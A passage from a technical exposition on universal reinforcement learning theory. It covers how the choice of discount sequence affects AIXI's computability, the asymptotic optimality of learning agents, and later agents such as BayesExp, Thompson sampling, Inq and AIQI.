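The older definition, which Leike and Hutter call iterative, multiplies the total reward up to step m by the probability of all the percepts up to step m, and then lets m grow without limit. The definition they call recursive multiplies each reward by the probability of the percepts up to that reward only. The two agree if the probabilities add up to 1. They can differ for a semimeasure because, if the percepts stop, the iterative definition leaves out the rewards that came before.

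For example, suppose action α brings a reward of 1, after which no more percepts arrive, and action β brings a reward of 0.01, followed by zeros forever. The recursive value is higher for α. The iterative value of α is 0 because its percept sequence ends, so an agent that maximizes iterative value chooses β and receives a hundredth of the reward.

The iterative definition is also harder to compute. Each extra step under the recursive definition can only add reward, so a partial calculation gives a lower bound. Under the iterative one, an extra step may also remove probability from earlier rewards, so the estimate may move in either direction. With discounting over an infinite lifetime, this raises the upper bound for AIXI by one level, to level 4 for the exact policy and level 3 for an ε-optimal one. With a fixed lifetime, no limit over m is needed, and Leike and Hutter found the same levels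 for both definitions.

A fixed lifetime has no other advantage in their results. If m is a single known number, the agent only needs a finite table of actions, and some program contains the right table, though we may not know which program. Leike and Hutter therefore ask for one program that works for every m, which is as hard as the discounted problem.

The discount sequence matters most when the agent knows its environment. To find the effective horizon, the agent must know the total weight after a given step. Leike and Hutter assume that each weight is computable, but their proof also needs the sum of all weights, Γ_1, to be computable, which does not follow. Suppose step t gets an extra weight of 2^{−i} whenever the i-th program stops after exactly t steps. Each weight is computable, but the total is not, because it depends on which programs ever stop. Geometric and power weights with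 computable parameters do have computable totals.

An algorithm can approximate Hutter's universal discount 2^{−K(t)} from below but cannot compute it, so even in a known computable environment Leike and Hutter's method gives only a limit computable ε-optimal policy. The universal discount does not change the upper bounds for AIXI, because they require only that the weights can be approximated from below.

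### Approximating value from below

The lower bounds on value exist only because rewards are non-negative. Wyeth and Hutter examine this condition for general utility functions, using a pessimistic value in which a history that stops early receives the utility of its worst possible continuation. If the utility function is continuous and non-negative, and an algorithm can approximate both the utility and the environment from below, an algorithm can approximate the pessimistic value from below. The same is true of the highest pessimistic value that any policy can reach.

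When the value is a discounted sum of non-negative rewards and a reward of 0 is possible, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. This adds nothing to the sum, so the pessimistic value equals the recursive value. If the smallest possible reward were 0.2, the worst continuation would add a reward of 0.2 at every missing step and the two values would differ, but an algorithm could still approximate both from below.

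With negative rewards, the recursive value itself loses this property. If rewards of 0 and 1 become 0 and −1, every lower bound turns into an upper bound. An algorithm can then approximate the value from above, but in general not from below. (Whether percepts that stop should count as the agent's death is a separate question.)

The property holds for the value at the start. After some history, the agent divides by the probability of that history, which it can also only approximate from below, so the result may be too high or too low. Wyeth and Hutter note that the agent can skip the division, since dividing doesn't change which policy is best.

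### What this means for AIXItl

Hutter considered two ways to turn AIXI into a program that actually runs. The more direct one restricts the mixture to environment programs with at most l bits and at most t steps of running time. The agent still has to search through all sequences of actions and percepts up to its horizon h, so the cost of each action is proportional to

(number of actions × number of percepts)^h · 2^l · t.

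The time needed to compute an optimal policy by exhaustive search grows exponentially with the horizon. Hutter dismissed this approach as useless in practice because in chess it would only match brute-force players, which play very poorly.

AIXItl avoids the factor that depends on h because the programs it chooses between can plan by any method. It first finds the programs it can admit by checking all 2^p strings of p bits as possible proofs, which takes time proportional to p² · 2^p. Each action then takes time proportional to 2^l · t. If l is only 100, there are about 10^30 programs to run for each action.

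AIXItl always selects a program with the highest justified value among those within the limits that have such a proof. These values are estimates, not actual rewards. A program has no influence if it acts well but cannot justify its actions in time, or if its proof is longer than p bits. A program that takes over in the middle of another's plan may also be unable to continue it, which Hutter compares to taking over another player's chess game.

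Approximation from below ensures that suitable programs exist. A program can output the best lower bound on AIXI's value that it finds in a fixed time, along with the matching action. Given enough time, this bound gets arbitrarily close to the true value. Hutter therefore expected AIXItl to approach AIXI as its three limits grow. According to Wyeth and Hutter, approximation from below can be used to prove this convergence, depending on the strength of the proof system.

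Leike shows how a proof system can be too weak. Suppose AIXItl uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. He modifies the reference machine so that it also searches for a contradiction in these axioms. If it found one, every program would report a value of 2, although no true value exceeds 1. Assuming the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds, so the modified machine behaves like the original.

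But a proof that some program never overestimates its value would now also prove that the search never succeeds, and so that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. So no program passes the test, whatever the limits on time and length, and AIXItl has no program to run.

Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated because ε-optimal AIXI is already limit computable. An agent can run that approximation for a fixed time at each step and use its current output as the action. This agent is computable, needs no proofs and approaches AIXI as the time allowed increases. However, nobody can tell how much time is enough, and Hutter had described this kind of convergence as extremely slow.

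## Can an agent learn to act optimally under every discount sequence?

AIXI maximises its expected reward in the mixture ξ, but a policy that is optimal for ξ can still do badly in the true environment μ. An agent that starts without knowing μ is bound to make mistakes, so we can only require that they become small or rare as it gains experience. In their 2011 paper *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter showed that whether any policy can achieve this in every computable environment depends on the discount sequence.

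The paper's environments are deterministic, so the same action after the same history always produces the same percept. Rewards lie in [0, 1], and there are finitely many actions and observations. The discount weights have a finite sum, but the weights from any time onward must have a positive sum, which excludes a fixed lifetime. Policies are fixed functions from histories to actions, with no random choices, and the negative results below depend on this restriction.

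### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Let V*(μ | h_{<t}) be the highest value that any policy can reach in μ after the history h_{<t}. The gap of a policy π at time t is

V*(μ | h_{<t}) − V(π, μ | h_{<t}),

where h_{<t} is the history that π itself has produced in μ. The policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap tends to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gaps at steps 1 to n tends to zero as n grows, again in every environment.

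Suppose an agent with γ = 0.95 passes up a reward of 1 at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and otherwise acts perfectly. Its gap is at least 0.05 at each of these steps, so the gap does not converge to zero and the policy is not strongly optimal. But only 19 of these steps fall in the first million, and each lost reward adds at most 1 to the sum of all the gaps. The average gap over the first million steps is therefore about 0.00002, and it keeps falling.

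Lattimore and Hutter chose the weakest limit on mistakes they considered sensible, but under some discount sequences no agent can meet even that limit. A stricter limit could, for instance, have allowed fewer than log n serious errors in the first n steps.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out that without dividing by Γ_t, every value would shrink to zero along with the remaining discount weight, so every policy would count as asymptotically optimal.

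Both definitions compare a policy with the best that is still possible from its current position. Suppose an agent's first action is to go left, which leads to a reward of 0 forever, or right, which leads to a reward of 1 forever. Once the agent has gone left, every policy has a value of 0, so the agent's gap is zero and it counts as optimal.

Asymptotic optimality may seem too lenient, but no policy can match the best policy from the start in every environment. Leike shows this by pairing an environment in which left is a trap with its mirror image, in which right is the trap. Whatever the agent does first, it loses everything in one of the two. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as unavoidable when environments contain mistakes that nobody can undo. An asymptotically optimal agent may therefore have ruined its prospects before it learns to act optimally.

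Hutter had earlier studied a stricter property, self-optimising, which requires the gap to vanish on every infinite history, including those the policy would never produce. A policy given a history without exploration cannot learn what exploring would have revealed. Lattimore and Hutter's learning agent fails this requirement because it must choose its own actions in order to learn.

### No deterministic policy is strongly optimal

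The proof places a policy in a simple environment, shows how little it can explore there, and then builds a second environment that differs only where the policy never explores.

In the environment μ, the agent can play up or down and observes only its reward. Up always gives a reward of ½ and down gives 0, so the best value is ½ at every step. If π is strongly optimal, its value in μ must approach ½.

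The only way to explore in μ is to play down. A test starting at time t consists of playing down for H_t(¾) steps in a row, the fewest needed to use up at least a quarter of the remaining weight. During a test, π gives up a reward of ½ on that quarter, so its value at the start of the test is at most ⅜. A value that approaches ½ can drop to ⅜ only finitely often, so from some step T onward, π never begins a test that it completes.

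The environment ν gives the same rewards as μ until the agent completes a test that began at T or later. From the last step of that test onwards, down gives a reward of 1. In ν, π receives the same rewards as in μ, so it takes the same actions, never completes such a test and never has a value above ½. An agent that plays down from time t onwards receives 0 for H_t(¾) − 1 steps, which carry less than a quarter of the weight, and then 1 on every step, so its value is above ¾. The gap of π in ν therefore exceeds ¼ at every step from T onwards.

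With γ = 0.95, a test lasts six steps and reduces the agent's value in μ by 0.13. In ν, the policy of always playing down has a value of at least 0.77.

A test has to fill a fixed share of the horizon because an agent might be able to run shorter tests forever and still be strongly optimal. Under the weights 1/(t(t+1)), playing down once at time t reduces the value by only 1/(2(t+1)), which tends to zero. A test under these weights lasts a third of the agent's age, and a strongly optimal agent can run only finitely many tests of that length.

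The policy π does not have to be computable, because the program for ν simply contains the number T, and nobody has to know how to find it. But the program does have to calculate the length of a test, so the discount weights and their remaining sum Γ_t must be computable. Lattimore and Hutter thought it likely that some incomputable discount sequences do allow strongly optimal policies, though probably only pathological ones. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) points out that random choices can also avoid the impossibility result, because a randomised agent can let its probability of exploring fall to zero and still explore infinitely often.

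### No computable policy is weakly optimal

The proof resembles the proof that no program can be AIXI. Let μ run the program for π and give reward 1 whenever the agent's action differs from the one π would choose after the same history, and 0 otherwise. Then π receives 0 at every step, while the best policy receives 1, so the gap is always 1 and so is its average. The argument does not depend on the discount sequence.

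Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a program with a random number generator could be weakly optimal, although they thought it unlikely. A small change to the environment shows that it can't be. With two actions, the environment calculates the program's probability of choosing each to within 0.01 and gives a reward of 1 only for the one that seems less likely. The program chooses the rewarded action with a probability of at most 0.51, so its value is never above 0.51, while the best policy again earns 1 at every step. This argument applies to any program that always outputs an action.

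This result matters more if the world is hostile to the agent. The environment in the proof is about as complex as the agent's policy and is designed to make that particular policy fail. Lattimore and Hutter doubt that the world is generally like this, but they note that an environment with another learning agent in it could lead to an arms race in complexity.

The result also depends on using the class of all computable environments. If a program can list the environments in a smaller class, Lattimore and Hutter's learning agent becomes computable, given a source of random bits. One such class consists of finite-state Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards. The hostile environment still exists, but it lies outside the smaller class.

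### Why a far-sighted agent cannot explore enough

No computable policy is weakly optimal, and under the weights 1/(t(t+1)) no incomputable policy is either, because the horizon is too long.

To learn about delayed rewards, an agent has to explore for a whole effective horizon at a time, and do so infinitely often, because the environment may change after any step. The share of time a weakly optimal agent spends on exploration that lowers its reward must also shrink to zero. These requirements conflict when the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age.

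Lattimore and Hutter again begin with an environment μ in which up is always better. Up gives a reward of ½ and down gives ¼, so the agent loses ¼ on each step it explores. A test that begins at time s now lasts s steps, with the agent playing down from step s to step 2s − 1. Because Γ_t = 1/t, the test carries exactly half of the discount weight that remains at its start.

Suppose π makes such a test in μ. At any time t from s to 3s/2, the rest of the test carries a share 1 − t/(2s) of the remaining weight, which is at least ¼. The gap at each of these steps is therefore at least ¼ · ¼ = 1/16, and there are at least s/2 of them. Averaged over the first 2s steps, the gap is at least

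(s/2 · 1/16)/(2s) = 1/64.

If π made infinitely many tests, the average gap would be at least 1/64 infinitely often, so it could not tend to zero. A weakly optimal policy must therefore stop making full tests after some step T.

Making the tests rarer does not help. An agent that tests itself only after a thousand steps, a million, a billion and so on has still spent half its life on each test by the time that test ends. The test that starts after a million steps lasts another million, and the agent gives up a total reward of 250,000 during it.

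The environment ν agrees with μ until the agent completes a test that began at T or later, and after that down pays 1. (The paper's case table for ν pays ½ for down and ¼ for up before the reward is unlocked. This appears to be a slip, because ν would then differ from μ at once and the argument would not work.) Since π makes no such test, it acts in ν as it does in μ, and its value is at most ½. An agent that begins a test at time t ≥ T and keeps playing down has a value of

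½ · ¼ + ½ · 1 = ⅝.

The gap of π is therefore at least ⅛ at every step from T onwards, so the average gap cannot tend to zero. As in the first proof, the program for ν contains only the number T and does not need to run π, so the argument also covers incomputable policies.

An agent with γ = 0.95 would lose almost nothing by ignoring such a reward. If it began a test at step 100, the reward it unlocked would carry 0.6% of the remaining weight, and a test begun at step 1,000 would unlock a reward with far less. Only rewards that the agent can unlock within its constant horizon matter to it, and looking for those takes up a shrinking share of its time.

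### A policy that learns under geometric discounting

Lattimore and Hutter turn this observation into a policy and prove that it is weakly optimal under geometric weights. The policy uses a list μ_1, μ_2, … of all deterministic computable environments. At each step, it adopts the first environment on the list that fits the whole history as its model, and normally takes the best action for that model.

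At step n, the agent begins a burst of exploration with probability 1/n. The burst lasts about log n steps, and if there are two actions, the agent chooses between them by tossing a fair coin at each step. With natural logarithms, it begins about 14 bursts in its first million steps and spends roughly a hundred steps exploring.

The proof has three parts.

1. The model eventually stops changing. Once the history contradicts an environment, it contradicts it forever, so the agent only ever moves down the list. It never moves past the true environment μ, which always fits. It must therefore settle on some model ν, which may or may not be μ.

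2. The best policy for ν is also good in μ, on average. Suppose instead that its average gap in μ keeps returning to nearly some ε above zero. Then there are so many steps with a gap of at least ε/4 that the sum of 1/t over them is infinite. Bursts begin with probability 1/t, so with probability 1 infinitely many of them begin at such steps. By the Approximation Lemma, following the truly best policy for H_t(ε/4) steps from there would produce a percept that contradicts ν. Under geometric weights this horizon is a constant h, so sufficiently late bursts are long enough to cover it. Each of these has a probability of 2^{−h} of matching the best policy for h steps by luck. That probability is tiny, but it is the same for every burst and there are infinitely many bursts, so with probability 1 one of them succeeds. The history would then contradict ν, although the agent settled on ν precisely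 because nothing ever does.

3. Exploration itself costs little. The agent loses value only during a burst or shortly before one. With γ = 0.95 and a horizon of 59 steps, this affects on average fewer than 1,000 of the first million steps, and the share tends to zero. On all other steps, the agent follows the best policy for ν for a whole horizon, so its value is within 0.05 of that policy's value. The same argument works for any smaller tolerance with a longer, but still constant, horizon.

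The second part is sensitive to how often bursts begin and how long they last. If bursts began with probability 1/n² instead of 1/n, their expected number would be finite, and the agent would almost surely stop exploring. If they always lasted a single step, the agent could miss a reward that requires two unusual actions in a row. If they had to cover the whole horizon, which is 19t steps for the weights 1/(t(t+1)) and ε = 0.05, the agent would be exploring 95% of the time. At a late step n, it would be free of exploration only if no burst had begun since about step n/20, which has a probability of 1/20.

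The policy's coin tosses can be replaced by a suitable sequence of results fixed in advance. The tosses work in each computable environment with probability 1. Since there are only countably many such environments, the tosses also work in all of them at once with probability 1. Some fixed sequence of results therefore works in every computable environment, and an agent that reads its exploratory actions from this sequence is deterministic. No program can produce such a sequence along with the rest of the policy, because the policy would then be computable.

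The list of environments is another obstacle to computing the policy, because no algorithm can filter out every program that stops producing percepts.

The guarantee gives no useful bound on how long the agent takes to learn. Suppose the agent is in the environment from the first proof, where six downs in a row unlock a reward of 1, but its model predicts no reward for them. Only a burst containing six downs in a row exposes the error, and the agent has roughly a one in three chance of producing one in its first million steps. Mistakes that take more steps to reveal can go undetected for far longer. A gap of 0.05 may need 59 particular actions, and bursts reach that length only at about step 10^25. Lattimore and Hutter concede that people usually care about more immediate behaviour.

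They expected their policy to act much like AIXI if the list put simpler environments first. Unlike their policy, AIXI can stop exploring for good, so it is not weakly optimal.

### Where the boundary lies

The paper settles the question for geometric weights, which give a constant horizon, and for weights of 1/(t(t+1)), which give a horizon proportional to the agent's age. It also includes a conjecture about each side.

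They expected the positive result to extend to every discount sequence whose horizon grows at most in proportion to log t. The bursts would have to be as long as the new horizon, and the probability of starting one would have to change to keep exploration rare. They also expected the negative result to hold for every computable discount sequence whose horizon exceeds a fixed multiple of t infinitely often, though they thought the proof would be messy. Neither conjecture covered horizons in between, such as those that grow with √t, and they listed a complete classification as an open question.

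Lattimore settled both conjectures in his thesis, *Theory of general reinforcement learning* (2013). As Leike states the theorems, the answer depends on the ratio H_t(ε)/t. If this ratio fails to tend to zero for some ε, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in the class of computable environments. If it tends to zero for every ε, and the horizon never shrinks as the agent ages, a weakly optimal policy exists. This second result covers horizons that grow logarithmically or with √t, and it also holds when the environment's percepts are random. Its proof uses an agent that explores when it expects to learn enough from doing so, rather than one that explores in longer bursts, as Lattimore and Hutter had suggested.

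The table applies these theorems to the discount sequences whose horizons are already known.

| Weights γ_t | Growth of the horizon | Strongly optimal deterministic policy? | Weakly optimal deterministic policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ^t | constant | no | yes, but incomputable |
| e^{−√t}/√t | proportional to √t | no | yes, but incomputable |
| t^{−β}, β > 1 | proportional to t | no | no |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | proportional to t | no | no |
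| 1/(t ln² t) | faster than any fixed multiple of t | no | no |

An incomputable weakly optimal agent can still be approximated. Leike constructed one that is limit computable, which puts it at the same level of computability as ε-optimal AIXI.

These results count against the power weights that Hutter recommended. Those weights make an agent more patient with age, so a reward would still be worth having even if the environment withheld it until the agent completed a test as long as its whole past.

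The sequence e^{−√t}/√t is a compromise because its horizon grows without limit, but more slowly than the agent's age. An old enough agent can therefore plan for rewards at any fixed delay and still have time to explore. For ε = 0.05, the horizon falls from 69% of the agent's age at age 100 to 6% at age 10,000. The classification does not cover Hutter's universal discount 2^{−K(t)}, because the environments in the negative proofs could not calculate the length of a test.

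## Which later agents do learn, and what do they require of the horizon?

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. As Lattimore and Hutter recount, Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Later agents do better because they explore even when AIXI would expect exploring to reduce its reward. Most of their guarantees hold only if the effective horizon grows slowly or not at all.

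### How AIXI stops exploring

Orseau returned to the problem in a 2013 paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*. In Leike's proof of its main result, the discount sequence determines how much reward the agent gives up by exploring.

In the environment μ, action β gives a reward of ½, and action α leads into a corridor without rewards that returns the agent to its starting point. A corridor entered at time t is H_t(1/t) steps long, so at most 1/t of the remaining discount weight is left when the agent gets out. At t = 100, the corridor lasts 90 steps if γ = 0.95 and 9,900 steps under the weights 1/(t(t+1)). Either way, an agent that enters it has a value of at most 0.01, compared with ½ for repeating β.

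As in the proof that no program can be AIXI, the weight of μ never falls below its initial level w, so AIXI can always expect at least w/2 from repeating β. If it entered the corridor infinitely often, it would eventually learn to expect less than w/2 from entering. But AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected value, so after some time t_0 it never enters again.

A second environment is identical to μ up to t_0 and gives a reward of 1 for α from then on. AIXI never discovers this, and its gap is exactly ½ at every later step. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

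An agent with a longer horizon does no better, because the corridor lengthens with the horizon. The program for μ only needs to be able to compute that horizon, which is why Orseau's title refers to computable horizon functions.

### Bad priors and the horizon

Orseau's result holds for every reference machine. Leike and Hutter designed machines that punish any departure from a chosen policy π, and on these AIXI might not explore even once. Their mixture gives weight ½ to an environment ν, which punishes departure, and ε/2 to the ordinary mixture ξ. While the agent follows π, ν behaves just like ξ, so no observation can change their relative weights. Departing is therefore worth at most ε/(1+ε). With ε = 0.01, AIXI never abandons a policy that it expects to earn more than 1% of the maximum.

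If π predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI does the same, which is worse than guessing at random. A machine that makes AIXI follow π in this way can still run the ordinary machine's programs with only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or about seven for ε = 0.01.

The horizon determines how completely a bad prior controls the agent. With a fixed lifetime of m steps, Leike and Hutter can make any policy, even an incomputable one, the only optimal policy for the whole lifetime, because a finite table can store its actions. With discounting over an infinite horizon, the policy must be computable, and they guarantee only that the agent imitates it for an initial stretch that carries nearly all the discount weight. Covering 99% of the weight takes about 90 steps under geometric discounting with γ = 0.95, and about 100 steps when step t has weight 1/(t(t+1)).

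AIXI does learn to predict sequences if it cares only about the next reward. When it expects π to earn nothing at the next step, it can depart from π without expecting to lose reward, and it then learns that the threatened punishment does not follow.

A growing horizon can also help. In ergodic Markov decision processes, where no mistake is permanent, an agent can learn the environment to a given accuracy in a fixed number of steps. As the horizon grows, the value lost during those steps becomes a vanishing share of the total, so a Bayesian agent that considers only such environments is strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike notes that with a bounded horizon, a bad prior can still prevent the agent from becoming optimal.

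### BayesExp: exploring when there is enough to learn

Lattimore's positive result of 2013 is for an agent called BayesExp. BayesExp normally acts like AIXI, but at each step it also calculates the expected information gain from exploring, which is how far it expects its weights on the candidate environments to move. If the best exploratory plan has an expected gain above a threshold ε_t, the agent follows that plan for H_t(ε_t) steps. The threshold falls to zero over time.

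BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in every environment of its class, including random ones, if H_t(ε) never shrinks with age and

H_t(ε_t)/(ε_t · t) → 0.

The condition limits the time spent exploring. The agent can gain only a finite amount of information, so by time t it can begin at most about C/ε_t bursts of exploration, for some constant C. Each burst lasts at most H_t(ε_t) steps, and their combined length must become negligible compared with t. With γ = 0.95 and a threshold of 1/√t, the ratio above is 13.5% at age one million and 0.2% at age ten billion. A suitable threshold exists whenever H_t(ε)/t tends to zero for every fixed ε. No suitable threshold exists under the discount 1/(t(t+1)), where the ratio is 380 even at a constant ε = 0.05.

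The total information is finite only if the prior has finite entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to identify an environment drawn from it. AIXI's weights 2^{−K(ν)} have infinite entropy. Cohen and colleagues, whose agent also seeks information, instead use weights proportional to 2^{−(1+δ)K(ν)} for some δ > 0.

### Thompson sampling: acting on a random guess

William Thompson proposed a simpler method in 1933 for choosing between treatments or slot machines with unknown payoffs. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, adapted it to arbitrary countable classes of environments. The agent repeats two steps:

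1. Draw one environment ρ at random, using its current weights as probabilities.
2. Follow the best policy for ρ for H_t(ε_t) steps, where ε_t falls to zero over time.

They proved that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean. For every environment in the class, the gap at time t, averaged over the agent's random draws and the environment's percepts, tends to zero. The theorem requires the discount weights to have a finite sum but places no limit on how fast the horizon grows.

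If the agent draws an environment that predicts too much reward, it acts on that prediction, observes less reward than expected, and corrects the error. An environment that predicts too little reward may go uncorrected, but the true environment also keeps a positive weight, so the agent continues to draw it, or others like it, and finds rewards that the pessimistic environments did not predict.

This argument still holds when the horizon is long, because a Bayesian agent's predictions about its own policy become accurate over the whole infinite future, and a Thompson agent's policy includes some chance of following each plausible candidate for a full horizon.

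This result is compatible with the failure of deterministic policies under 1/(t(t+1)). A deterministic policy in a deterministic environment produces one history, so optimality in mean would be the same as strong optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter ruled out. For a random policy, the average over possible histories can behave differently from the average over time along a single history.

Suppose, for illustration, that the n-th draw is bad with probability 1/n, independently of the others. The chance that the agent is following a bad draw at time t tends to zero, but bad draws never stop, because the sum of 1/n is infinite. Under the discount 1/(t(t+1)), an agent that makes a draw at age t with ε_t = 0.05 follows it until age 20t. By the time a bad draw ends, it has taken up 95% of the agent's life, so the average gap along the agent's history need not converge.

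Leike and colleagues left open whether their agent is weakly optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* calls it weakly optimal, but the 2016 theorem does not establish this.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, even with geometric weights. In one counterexample, action β gives a reward of ½, and the agent can look for a hidden reward only by taking action α twice, with no reward for doing so. If there is no hidden reward, the agent would do better to turn back after the first α. But a Thompson agent is committed to the environment it sampled, so it takes the second α anyway. With γ = 0.95, its value falls short of the optimal value by at least 0.024 infinitely often.

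Commitment can also lose a lot of reward early on. Suppose one of a hundred slot machines pays 1 on every play, the other ninety-nine pay nothing, and a further machine is known to pay 0.99. With γ = 0.95, AIXI would keep playing the 0.99 machine. A Thompson agent tries about fifty machines on average before it finds the best one. If it plays each for a horizon of 59 steps, it spends nearly 3,000 steps earning nothing.

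### Regret, if the environment allows recovery

Regret measures the reward an agent has already lost, which optimality in mean does not. It is the highest expected total reward that any policy could earn in the first m steps minus the expected total that the agent earns, both undiscounted. In an environment with traps, regret can grow in proportion to m, so Leike and colleagues restrict the environment.

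An environment is recoverable if early bad decisions eventually stop mattering. More exactly, compare an agent that has followed the best policy up to time t with one that has followed any other policy, and suppose both act optimally from t onwards. The environment is recoverable if the largest possible difference between their expected values tends to zero as t grows.

Their theorem states that regret per step tends to zero if the true environment is recoverable, the policy is asymptotically optimal in mean, and the discount sequence meets three conditions:

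- Every weight is positive. An agent has no reason to act well at a step with weight 0, but regret counts that step in full.
- The weights never increase. Otherwise, the agent might make its costly mistakes at steps with unusually low weights.
- H_t(ε)/t tends to zero for every ε. If the horizon grew in proportion to age, the agent could repeatedly spend a fixed share of its life exploring.

The last condition enters the proof through a bound that resembles Hutter's comparison of discounted and average reward. If the discounted average of future losses is below ε from time t_0 onwards, the total loss up to step m is at most

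t_0 + ε(m − t_0 + 1) + (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) · H_m(ε).

For ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, the last term is about 65 however large m is. With the discount function 1/(t(t+1)), it is 21m, which is useless as a bound because no agent can lose more than m.

Geometric weights meet all three conditions, but they make recoverability very hard to satisfy. Suppose repairing a mistake always takes ten steps without reward. With γ = 0.95, those steps carry 40% of the remaining weight at every age, so the loss never shrinks and the environment is not recoverable. With the weights e^{−√t}/√t, they carry about 39% at age 100, 5% at age 10,000 and 0.5% at age one million. These weights also meet the three conditions, and their growing horizon makes many more environments recoverable.

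For Thompson sampling, only the true environment has to be recoverable. The corresponding result for a Bayesian agent requires every environment in its mixture to be recoverable and the agent to know m in advance.

### How random exploration makes strong optimality possible

The 2011 theorem rules out strong asymptotic optimality only for deterministic policies. A random policy can explore less and less often without ever stopping. In 2015 Leike and Hutter still listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, citing this theorem.

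In some computable environments, exploring at random moments is not enough. Suppose an agent has an opportunity to learn only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it will explore at just one of these steps on average over its entire life. The probability of exploring therefore has to depend on what there is to learn.

Cohen and colleagues built such an agent in 2019 and named it Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. For every length m, Inq works out the m-step expedition with the highest expected information gain. At each step it either takes the next action of some expedition, including those that could have begun up to m − 1 steps earlier, or takes the action with the highest expected reward. The probability of following a particular expedition of length m at a given step is

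min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η · expected information gain},

where η is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1, and the second makes exploration fade as the agent runs out of things to learn.

Inq never commits to finishing an expedition. To complete a six-step expedition, it has to select that expedition six times in a row, each time with a probability of at most 1/252. This is extremely inefficient, but a Thompson agent fails to be strongly optimal because it does commit. A policy's value is an expectation over its future random choices, so an expedition that Inq will probably abandon at the next step hardly lowers the value of its policy.

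The theorem requires a bounded horizon, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a number m, which may depend on ε but not on t, such that Γ_{t+m}/Γ_t ≤ ε at all times t. Under this condition, Inq's gap tends to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, including random ones.

1. The agent can gain only finitely much information, so the probability of exploring tends to zero.
2. If even the most informative expeditions of length m have almost nothing left to teach, the agent's predictions for every m-step plan must be nearly correct.
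3. Rewards more than m steps ahead can change the value by at most ε, so the plan that looks best to the agent is nearly the best in reality.
4. Since exploration has become rare, the agent probably follows that plan for all m steps.

Step 2 holds for each fixed m. If m has to grow with the agent's age, the predictions may never become accurate over the whole horizon.

Cohen and colleagues also tested an approximation of Inq in simulated grids with one source of reward. In grids of 400 cells, it did about as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling. They suggest that the Thompson agent often sampled an environment whose reward lay beyond its planning depth, and then moved at random. All the agents planned six steps ahead, but their effective horizon was 299 steps (for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05), so the experiment is better evidence about shallow planning than about the theorem.

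### AIQI: learning without a model of the environment

All these agents weigh up possible environments. Yegon Kim and Juho Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* introduces AIQI, which predicts its own future reward instead. For each action, AIQI predicts the discounted reward it will collect over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M levels. It picks a random action with a fixed probability τ, and otherwise takes the action with the highest prediction. Because each true total becomes known only H steps later, AIQI rotates among N separate predictors, with N at least H.

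The guarantee is slightly weaker than strong optimality. One chooses a tolerance ε, then sets H, M, N and τ to suit it. With probability 1, the limit superior of the gap is at most ε, so the gap eventually stays below any number larger than ε. The gap need not vanish, because AIQI never stops exploring. For γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, sufficient settings are H = 162, M = 4,000, N = 252 and τ = 1/4,000.

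Constant exploration gives every plan of a given length a fixed chance of being tried, but that chance can be tiny. With these settings and two available actions, the proof relies on sequences of 91 actions, each with a guaranteed probability of about 10^−355.

AIQI's predictors must also include the true distribution of its future rewards, which depends on how AIQI will act. Kim and Lee satisfy this circular condition with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that can answer questions about programs that consult it.

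AIQI's theorem is proved for geometric weights and extends to sequences for which the ratio γ_{t+1}/γ_t eventually stays below some λ < 1. Every such sequence has a bounded horizon, but some sequences with bounded horizons do not meet this condition. If you halve every second weight of a geometric sequence with γ = 0.95, the ratio alternates between 0.475 and 1.9. The horizon remains bounded, so Inq's theorem applies, but AIQI's does not as stated.

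### Comparing the conditions

Every guarantee in the table covers geometric weights.

| Agent | Guarantee | Condition on the discount | Covers e^{−√t}/√t? | Covers 1/(t(t+1))? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | average gap tends to 0 with probability 1 | horizon never shrinks, and H_t(ε)/t → 0 for every ε | yes | no |
| Thompson sampling | expected gap tends to 0 | finite sum | yes | yes |
| Thompson sampling, recoverable environment | regret per step tends to 0 | positive, never increasing, and H_t(ε)/t → 0 for every ε | yes | no |
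| Inq | gap tends to 0 with probability 1 | bounded horizon | no | no |
| AIQI | limit superior of the gap is at most a chosen ε | γ_{t+1}/γ_t eventually below some λ < 1 | no | no |

Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but they have no proof. The environments on which deterministic policies fail under 1/(t(t+1)) don't prove it, because a random policy can succeed in them. There, a test that begins at step s lasts s steps. The agent can begin its n-th test at s = 2^n, starting with n = 3, and give up at each step with probability (ln n)/s. It then completes the n-th test with a probability of roughly 1/n. These probabilities sum to infinity, so it completes infinitely many tests and finds any hidden reward. The expected length of a test is at most s/ln n, a vanishing share of the horizon,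 so the gap still tends to zero where there is no hidden reward.

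## Why does the universal intelligence measure cap total reward at 1?

The guarantees for learning agents hold only for some discount sequences, but a universal intelligence score has to be a single number. Legg and Hutter therefore wanted a way to total rewards that left the tester nothing to choose. They considered geometric and quadratic discounting, but decided to restrict the environments instead.

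### From two agents to one condition

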